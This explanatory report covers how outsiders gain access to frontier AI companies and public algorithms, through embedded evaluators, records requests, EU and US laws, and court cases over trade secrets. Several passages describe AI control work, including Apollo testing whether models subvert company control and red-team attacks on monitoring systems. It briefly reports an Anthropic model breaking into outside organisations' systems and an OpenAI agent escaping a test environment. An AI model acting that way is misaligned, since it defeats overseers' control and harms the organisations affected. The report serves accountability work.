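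A few days later, OpenAI published its own list of four areas for assessment and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible for a security hole that an attacker could use. It is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because an attacker couldn't exploit that.

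The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. According to Anthropic's summary, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and its promise is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company can partner with an auditor without giving it anything like an employee's access. In November, OpenAI had to explain which of its promises it was keeping.

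### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that their permissions were almost the same as those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its own results and that Anthropic has no veto over them. However, the company can require METR to redact some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

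Anthropic said it made the arrangement because it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, since some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions. The company also said it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

### What OpenAI agreed to

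On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR and Apollo Research had tested its models before. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI gave each organisation a defined task.

| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
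| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access; a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring has preliminary agreement |
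| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

Transluce described its conditions in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning traces, selected internal tests, and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

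The most damaging restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. A main reason to embed evaluators is that serious problems can arise inside a company long before it releases a model. If Transluce finds such a problem, it can't tell the public, but the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, will receive the unredacted findings. That is a useful safeguard if the committee acts on them, but the public will have no way to know whether it does.

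Apollo's terms restrict what its team can learn from conversations. OpenAI pre-approves a list of employees whom the evaluators may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, NPR reported. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

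A company has some reason for such rules, since an employee's casual remark may be wrong and publishing it could make it look like an official statement. But an employee with doubts about a project is unlikely to share them if the evaluator must first notify the company. After the October dismissals, OpenAI's staff had particular reason to be careful.

### How the arrangements compare with the letter

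The two companies differ most on the letter's fifth condition, on access. Anthropic seems to come close to meeting it, but OpenAI does not, as its own evaluators acknowledge. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter two months earlier, so the terms suggest that an evaluator has little bargaining power when only the company can grant access.

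Both companies do reasonably well on variety. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with Accenture and SecureBio, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face and other organisations.

They do less well on redaction. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "intellectual property and other non-public information", a far broader category than the critical interests in the letter. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Both evaluators can at least tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions.

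METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, but some of the other evaluators less clearly meet the letter's first condition, independence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's research staff.

The letter's protection against retaliation may be the hardest condition to secure. Transluce can appeal to executives and the board committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, but the terms it published include no promise that it will keep future access if it criticises the company. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, so OpenAI could drop a critical evaluator without expelling it, by declining to arrange another pilot. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details.

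Amodei promised "ongoing" access, which makes Anthropic less likely to end it quietly. But whether it continues is still up to Anthropic, since no law requires the company to keep METR in its offices.

### Whether revocable access is a check

Defenders of embedded evaluation can point to two three-week exercises this year, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside researchers attacked the systems that the companies use to monitor their own AI agents. According to METR, whose staff took part in both, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities each time. Outsiders could not have done this with access only to a public product. Apollo Research says that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where a model is running.

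Invited evaluators can also work fast. METR published its first findings from the new access on November 5, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, although some of the work probably began earlier. By contrast, Australia's royal commission on Robodebt opened more than five years after the first leaks. A royal commission can compel answers, but no comparable body exists for frontier AI. A company may train several new models in the time it would take to create such a body.

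In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold, a level of ability meant to warn of greater danger ahead. NPR reported that METR's work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had caused alarm in the field and led to calls for regulation.

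In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The comparison with banking is misleading because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges also says that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade real oversight.

The last charge is hard to reconcile with what happened afterwards. Gyges wrote in mid-September, before Anthropic gave METR the right to publish without a veto and before METR used that right. A company that wanted only the appearance of oversight would have been unwise to invite a reviewer that had already called one of the company's reports inadequate.

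METR can't stop Anthropic from training or using a model, and it can't make the company answer a question. It can tell the public what it finds, but it relies on access that Anthropic can end. Removing METR after a critical report would bring the company bad publicity. Gradually restricting its access would attract much less attention. A company could answer requests more slowly, approve fewer of them or give the evaluators a less interesting project.

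Critics of OpenAI say its promise has already shrunk in this way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but argues that the pilot plainly falls short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI did not mention the pledge when it presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back.

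Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. She also argued that employees can help outside researchers find their blind spots, but not if the company chooses who may speak. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

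OpenAI's reply is partly fair, since a company might reasonably start small when letting people it doesn't know into its offices. But OpenAI already knew METR and Apollo, and Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI's claim that standards are lacking is also odd, since more than 100 people in the field had proposed some in September.

In this episode, competition worked both for and against openness. Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, so one company's invitation put pressure on a rival, which no Dutch city's invitation had done. But OpenAI then drew criticism for offering too little, and a company that had promised nothing would have been a less obvious target. Anthropic also faces a version of Rotterdam's penalty. METR has published five reviews of its risk reports since October 2025, and a reader who only counted the faults METR found might wrongly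 conclude that Anthropic is the most careless company in the industry.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different objection, which would apply even if companies couldn't revoke an evaluator's access. She thinks outside evaluators can play a valuable role, but talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors use settled methods to check standardised claims. AI companies don't make such claims about losing control of their models, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk. An evaluator's conclusion is therefore largely a matter of judgement, and other researchers can't improve on it unless they see the evidence. Readers of METR's November assessment, for example, got its conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them.

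One answer is to have evaluators test specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this design. The claims include that training did not encourage models to subvert the company's control, and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Readers can hold the company to specific claims like these even if they can't see all the evidence. But evaluators who see only a small part of the training can't test a claim about training in general.

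On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered OpenAI's limits on its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

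The public learned of this dispute less than three weeks after the pilot was announced. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described the right to explain its conditions and limitations, or "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the agreement. A silent exit like the one METR offered companies in February would have hidden the dispute. But Apollo's right to complain publicly does not entitle it to the missing training records, and OpenAI still decides whether to provide them.

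## Access required by law

A law can take the decision about access away from the organisation being examined. Some laws create a right that anyone can use. Someone who makes a public-records request, for example, usually doesn't have to give a reason and can publish whatever arrives. Rotterdam's model file came out under such a right. Other laws give powers to an official body, which may be able to demand written answers, test a product, order a company to commission an audit, or issue a subpoena (a binding order to produce documents or testify). The full story of Robodebt came out through a royal commission's use of its powers.

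Legal rights to request records seldom apply to private companies. Officials' powers to demand information do apply to them and can uncover much more than a records request, but the officials often have to keep what they learn confidential. Most of the law that now applies to frontier AI developers gives officials powers of this kind.

### What records requests brought back

Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 requests across a dozen countries over two years and obtained one complete model. The reporters had to argue or appeal in almost every country, and in some, such as Ireland, they also had to pay. Authorities typically objected that disclosure would help fraudsters or expose proprietary technology. These figures do not give a success rate, since one system could take several requests, but they show how much work it took to obtain a single model.

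Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, two American law professors, got a similar result in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They filed 42 requests in 23 US states about six predictive algorithms used by public bodies. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Secrecy was part of the reason, but many agencies also did not have the records, because nobody had written them or a contractor had never handed them over.

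The Electronic Privacy Information Center met the same problem when it asked US agencies about Fraudcaster, a fraud-detection product. According to Feathers, many agencies never replied, which is illegal. Others released contracts that required the supplier to deliver validation tests, but resisted the centre's requests for the results or called them confidential. The centre had not asked for the code or training data. Feathers seldom does either, because US agencies and appeals bodies have held that the most detailed information about privately built algorithms is off limits. Counts of successful requests therefore overstate how much access the law gives, since experienced requesters have stopped asking for some of the most useful material.

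*Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024) reviewed US records laws and court decisions on technologies such as licence-plate readers and gunshot detectors. It found that officials regularly rely on exemptions to withhold records, even in states that define a public record broadly. A determined requester can sometimes overcome a refusal in court, as happened in Spain in the BOSCO case.

One request for an algorithm went unusually well. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities had scored benefit recipients with the *fraudescorekaart*, a spreadsheet and short program that counted things like driving a taxi or living in a "risk neighbourhood" as signs of possible fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how the newsroom used records laws to get the scorecard in four months and then reconstructed its calculations. Internal emails showed that officials had phased it out nationally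 in 2020 because they worried about appearances after the childcare benefits scandal. Other documents showed that some municipalities were still using the same calculations in different software. After reporters approached them, four of these municipalities said they would stop.

The scorecard was easier to obtain partly because public bodies held it themselves, as a simple file from which anyone could work out every score. A frontier model is far more complex, and its developer keeps the weights even when an agency pays to use the model.

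### Public bodies that use language models

Records laws apply to officials who use a company's AI products. Unlike a phone call, a chatbot conversation leaves the exact text of what the official asked and what the model answered.

In Britain, New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain some of the ChatGPT queries of Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for AI. A request for his full history got nothing, as recorded in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). The magazine succeeded once it asked only for queries made "in an official capacity", according to London Freelance's *What’s been advising government on ‘AI’ policy?*. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "quantum" meant, and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT's reasons for the slow adoption included a lack of government support,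 according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. The government said his use of the technology did not replace advice from officials.

London Freelance asked whether Kyle should have declared a conflict of interest, since he was asking ChatGPT how to get more people to use products like ChatGPT. The records can't show whether the model's answer favoured its maker. To find out, someone would have to ask the same version of the model many such questions.

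Requests in the US have produced more. Two public broadcasters asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington state for two years of ChatGPT logs. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that Bellingham and Everett gave the fastest and fullest answers, while Seattle released its logs in instalments. Most of the conversations were mundane, such as requests for help with spreadsheets. But Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* reports that one Bellingham employee had asked ChatGPT to help "exclude" a company from a contract, and that the city ordered an independent investigation after the reporters found the exchange.

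The fullest disclosure so far came from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia. In the autumn of 2026, the journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions used to help write laws. Some refused, many were still searching when his article appeared in late November, and a handful sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, sent his entire ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions.

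Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) uses the transcripts to trace how a local law came about. Spell found another Georgia county's proposed rules for data centres and told ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland. The chatbot wrote most of the text, including the standards for water and noise. Less than three months later, the city council passed the ordinance 3–0, and one member praised the drafting without knowing who had done it. In another session, Spell asked for help rewording an email so that it would not sound as if the city had broken the law.

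Spell paid the same penalty for openness as Rotterdam, since officials elsewhere may have relied on chatbots just as heavily.

Officials at the US housing department, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and the city of Colorado Springs have refused such requests, and two of the three argued that the law protects officials' discussions before a decision. By September 2026 no US court had published a ruling on whether records laws cover officials' conversations with chatbots, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026).

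A request also fails if nobody keeps the conversation. British departments told New Scientist that they keep no record of what civil servants type into Redbox, the government's own chatbot, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). The minister's use of a commercial product was better recorded. In the US, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. A prompt is probably a record if an employee saves it in an agency system and uses it for official business, but a conversation that stays on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude may not be. Agencies can also destroy some prompts as soon as they no longer need them.

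### What the deployer's records leave out

The best account of how a public body used a language model came from a leak. In 2025, a source gave ProPublica reporters a memory card containing the code of an AI tool that DOGE had built to find contracts to cancel at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025). But records law ought to cover such code and prompts, since the National Archives' guidance lists code written by or for an agency among likely federal records.

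The tool sent roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract to a general-purpose OpenAI model and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. The instructions told the model to spare direct patient care but did not explain how the department worked or which contracts the law required. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

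The code let ProPublica (2025) identify several causes of these errors. The opening pages of a contract held little detail, the instructions were vague, and the model was old and, according to experts, unsuited to the task. All of these were the deployer's choices. ProPublica could not tell from the code how much harm the tool did. Its reporters found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, but the department said its staff had reviewed each decision several times.

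The code also did not show why the model turned $35,000 into $34 million, and a records request to the department would not have helped. The National Archives treats commercial AI software as a federal record only if an agency modifies it so much that the code becomes unique. In Rotterdam, the city held the model, so a requester could ask for it. An agency that uses ChatGPT has only its own prompts, logs and contract. A requester who obtained all of these would know no more than the agency, which may know very little about how the model was trained or tested.

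### What Brussels can demand

Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over the documents that the Act makes it keep, and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission suspects a large-scale risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API, which lets software send queries to a model, or through other technical means, including the source code, so its experts could go well beyond black-box access.

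The Commission got the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can restrict a model's availability and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a Commission spokesman added that it could withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

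The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered safety and copyright. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, would not say which companies had received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

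In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the EU AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The questions followed the attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An invited evaluator who received insufficient documents could only complain, but the AI Office can fine a company that fails to answer or gives misleading information.

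Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent had escaped from a testing environment. Stan nevertheless describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. The dispute matters because a power that starts only when a product goes on sale would miss the period in which Apollo Research and METR expect some of the worst problems to arise.

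All reported uses of these powers so far have been requests for information. Nobody has reported an evaluation under Article 92, so it is still unclear how much of a model the Commission would ask to see or whether a company would resist.

The public will probably see little of the answers because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A few outsiders hear more. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office described its enforcement work on November 16 to the Act's Advisory Forum, whose two co-chairs represent commercial and non-commercial interests.

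Another European law, the Digital Services Act, lets some outsiders examine company data themselves. Under Article 40, researchers apply to a national regulator for data from a very large online platform or search engine. If the regulator approves the researchers and their project, it sends the demand to the company, which must provide the data or offer an effective alternative. The researchers must belong to a research organisation and study the large-scale risks the service creates (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*). They must also publish their results free of charge.

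This arrangement combines an official's power with an outsider's freedom to publish. No law yet provides that combination for frontier models as such. Article 40 covers a chatbot only if the Commission has designated it a very large platform or search engine. It would not have covered the internal models that METR examined.

### What American officials can demand

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries give California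 some information about models before they go on sale, but the office relies on the company's own account and has no right to test a model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). For the smallest company covered, that maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The European maximum of 3 percent would be 15 times as much, and the gap is wider for larger companies.

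Illinois has gone further. Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. No other state had required this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer will then need a legally valid reason to refuse an audit, whereas OpenAI can currently refuse a request from Apollo because it prefers to.

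In *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) concludes from interviews about New York City's hiring-algorithm law that an audit requirement achieves little without access and enforcement. She could find only about 20 employers that had published an audit under the law. She recommends clear rules on what data auditors receive, serious penalties, and regulators who can inspect companies they suspect of avoiding the law.

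The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has used existing law to demand information from AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation begun that summer. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

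The FTC can obtain internal emails and question executives under oath, which none of the embedded evaluators can do. But its authority in this case covers unfair or deceptive business practices. It can investigate whether a company misled its customers about safety, so an investigation might pose little risk to a company that had honestly described a dangerous model.

| Law or power | Who can see what | What the public sees | Position in December 2026 |
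|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The AI Office: documents and answers; in an evaluation, the model itself | Announcements and any penalties | More than 30 companies questioned; no reported evaluation |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers: data from very large platforms and search engines | The researchers' results | In force |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services: incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions; a yearly anonymised summary of incidents from 2027 | In force |
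| New York's RAISE Act | State officials: incident reports | Safety frameworks | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditors, once a year | No audit results before 2028 | Takes effect in 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| FTC investigation | FTC staff: internal documents and testimony | Usually nothing unless the agency brings or settles a case | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |

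These powers have not extended the public's own rights to information. A reporter can normally request a report that a company has filed with a state agency, but California's legislators exempted the incident reports and internal risk summaries from the state's public-records law. Federal law similarly exempts material that the FTC compels in an investigation. A Californian can therefore learn more from a records request about how a city council uses ChatGPT than about a dangerous incident at OpenAI.

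### Slow law, costs and friendly officials

One objection to legal access is that it is slow. Kingsland's ordinance took effect before residents could have known that a chatbot had drafted it. Bloch-Wehba, the legal scholar, told Feathers that the real question is how to find out "before it's too late". AI companies release new models every few months, but Illinois's first audits are more than a year away.

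Much of this delay comes from writing the law or from organisations that resist it. Lighthouse Reports got the Dutch scorecard in four months, and the AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after it gained the power to enforce them. Incident-reporting deadlines of 15 days or 72 hours are also short. But a request only starts an investigation, and press reports up to late November described Brussels' questions to the companies but no findings. If a model could cause a catastrophe soon after a company trained it, officials would need the information before then, and most of these laws do not guarantee that.

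Definitions in a law can also go out of date. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that learned to build an equally capable model with less computing could fall outside the law. The EU uses a threshold too, but the Commission can apply the EU's strictest rules to a model below it if the model is capable enough. The EU's design is better, although it relies on officials noticing such models.

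Compliance costs are a stronger objection for some organisations than for others. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, even Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for their most basic audit is only 0.12 percent of that revenue. The money matters less than the time of senior safety staff, who might have to explain the same incident to California, New York and Brussels under different rules. Regulators could reduce this burden by agreeing to accept the same report. Anthropic has said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models, so a poorly targeted inquiry could do more damage than a routine audit.

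Even a records request can be expensive for a small public body, because someone has to search thousands of conversations for private information before releasing them. Kingsland avoided most of that work by handing over everything, but few cities could do that responsibly. Agencies would save money by choosing AI tools that store official conversations separately from the start.

The objection that officials are too close to the industry is harder to answer. A power is useless if the official who holds it does not want to use it. Britain's minister for AI was a keen user of ChatGPT, and the White House chose a voluntary agreement with the companies over binding rules. Legislators can also fail to create a power. In 2021 more than 30 Michigan legislators sponsored a bill requiring the state to hire an independent expert to audit MiDAS, its error-prone unemployment system, but the bill never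 left committee. Officials might also misuse a power, for example by investigating a company because it has criticised the government.

Having several authorities helps with both dangers. If US federal officials lose interest, EU and California officials can still ask questions, and a company that faces a politically motivated demand can challenge it in court. The AI Office has also shown some independence by rejecting the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered. Officials may still not act, and the government cases suggest that they often need outside prompting, such as Lighthouse Reports gave Sweden's privacy regulator.

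Outsiders would find it hard to push officials to act on frontier AI. If an AI company sent California's Office of Emergency Services an alarming report and the office did nothing, reporters could not use the state's public-records law to get the report and learn that the office had not acted.

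## Trade secrets and security as reasons to withhold

Laws that give outsiders a right to information usually let the organisation holding it refuse if disclosure would cause certain kinds of harm. Welfare authorities made such claims of harm to Lighthouse Reports, and AI companies now make similar ones to evaluators and legislators. Courts have spent about a decade deciding when these claims justify withholding information.

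### Commercial value, privacy and danger

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A recipe or a scoring formula can qualify. A trade secret can last indefinitely, whereas a patent requires the inventor to publish the invention and expires after about 20 years. However, the owner of a trade secret has no claim against a rival who discovers it independently. The law forbids people to steal the secret or to break a promise to keep it, but a court can still order the owner to hand it over.

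A public body that buys a secret formula and uses it to make decisions owes reasons to the people affected, even though the supplier has no such duty. The contract may forbid the body to share details of the formula, and in many cases the supplier never provided them. When someone who loses a job or a benefit asks why, the body can then truthfully reply that it doesn't know.

Refusals often mix commercial value with two other grounds, people's privacy and the danger of publication, and each justifies a different amount of secrecy. Commercial harm comes from competitors, so an owner loses little by showing the secret to a judge, or to an expert who is bound not to pass it on. Privacy protects the people in the data, which gave Rotterdam a good reason to withhold its training data but not its list of variables or its code. Danger can justify the most secrecy, since the harm may come from any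 reader and nobody can take back a published document. But it applies only to details that would help someone do harm, which may be a few pages of a long file.

### Spain's BOSCO case

BOSCO is a program that lets Spanish electricity suppliers check whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount for vulnerable consumers. In 2018 Civio, a Spanish nonprofit that monitors public bodies, asked the ministry in charge for the program's source code. The ministry did not reply. Spain's transparency council ruled in February 2019 that the ministry had to release the technical specification and test results, but accepted that intellectual property law protected the code.

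Civio went to court and lost in 2021 and again in 2024. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended the case, records how the grounds for refusal grew in number. The lower courts held that a public body can own the rights to its software like anyone else. They also relied on a government IT official, who said attackers could search the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach connected tax and social security databases. Some of the data at risk was very sensitive, such as whether an applicant had a disability or had suffered gender-based violence. The official also warned that intruders might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

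The appeal court added that secrecy did not prevent anyone from challenging an unlawful refusal, because the program was only a tool within an ordinary administrative procedure. But BOSCO gave no reasons for its decisions, so an applicant it wrongly rejected might not have known there was anything to challenge.

On September 11, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled for Civio and ordered the government to release the code. Spain's transparency law lists grounds for refusal, but officials must apply them proportionately and consider whether a stronger interest favours disclosure. According to Civio, the Supreme Court found that the lower courts had not weighed the interests for and against disclosure and had accepted the officials' warnings without question.

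The court first considered that BOSCO made decisions automatically, so a single error could deny the discount to thousands of people, whereas a clerk's mistake would affect only one. No independent authority checked such programs. The government had not explained how releasing the code would damage its intellectual property, and the court thought BOSCO deserved less protection because the state owned it and did not sell it.

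The court took security more seriously, accepting that opening the code might create risks. But it said that designers can generally foresee those risks and strengthen the system, and that outside examiners can find flaws the owner has missed. If the mere possibility of an attack justified withholding code, no one could ever obtain a government program's code. The court also agreed with Civio that the code was separate from applicants' personal data.

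Civio presents the ruling as a precedent for every algorithm that public bodies use on citizens. That may be right, but the exemptions still apply, and a government that could show a specific and serious weakness might still win. The Tribunal Supremo records that Civio asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could check whether the program applied the conditions in the law. For a system that follows written rules, releasing that part would answer the most important question while revealing much less than the full code.

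### What happened to companies' secrets

The Spanish government was defending its own software. In three other well-known cases, the secret belonged to a company.

The Houston school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, and wanted to dismiss those with low ratings. SAS, the software company that owned EVAAS, kept the equations and code secret even from the district. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed its claim to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct before they lost their jobs. The judge did not order SAS to publish anything, but wrote that if a public body makes serious employment decisions with secret algorithms that deny people a fair procedure, the remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district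 settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over unverifiable scores.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a judge could consider a defendant's risk scores at sentencing even though the company that produced them kept its method secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to prison referred to his high scores on COMPAS, the tool whose error rates ProPublica examined. Its maker, Northpointe, would not disclose how COMPAS weighed its inputs. The court found no violation of Loomis's rights because he could check the answers that went into the scores and the sentencing judge had not relied on the scores alone. It required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limits, including the company's secrecy. One justice added that the court had repeatedly asked both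 sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitles people in that position to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The court held that providing a complicated formula is not enough. The company has to explain how it used the person's data, which it might do by showing how different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see. EU countries may not allow companies to refuse such requests automatically on trade secret grounds.

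| Case | The secret | Did it win? | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSCO, Spain (2025) | The state's source code | No | Civio, under the court's order |
| Houston teachers, US (2017) | SAS's rating system | It stayed secret, but the district could no longer use unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers | The union's expert had limited access during the lawsuit |
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin (2016) | How COMPAS weighs its inputs | Yes | Neither the defendant nor the court |
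| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, EU (2025) | How a credit score was produced | Not automatically | An authority or court, which decides what the customer sees |

*Loomis* is the least convincing of these decisions, because the judges ruled on the fairness of a formula none of them had seen. A judge who is warned that a score might be unreliable still doesn't know whether it is too high or too low for the defendant.

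### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

The most important dispute so far about a frontier developer's secrets concerns how quickly Anthropic is improving its models and how much of that speed comes from AI. If models can help build their successors faster, outsiders will have less time to notice problems. Anthropic announced METR's embedded access while METR was still working on its assessment, which METR published on November 5, 2026.

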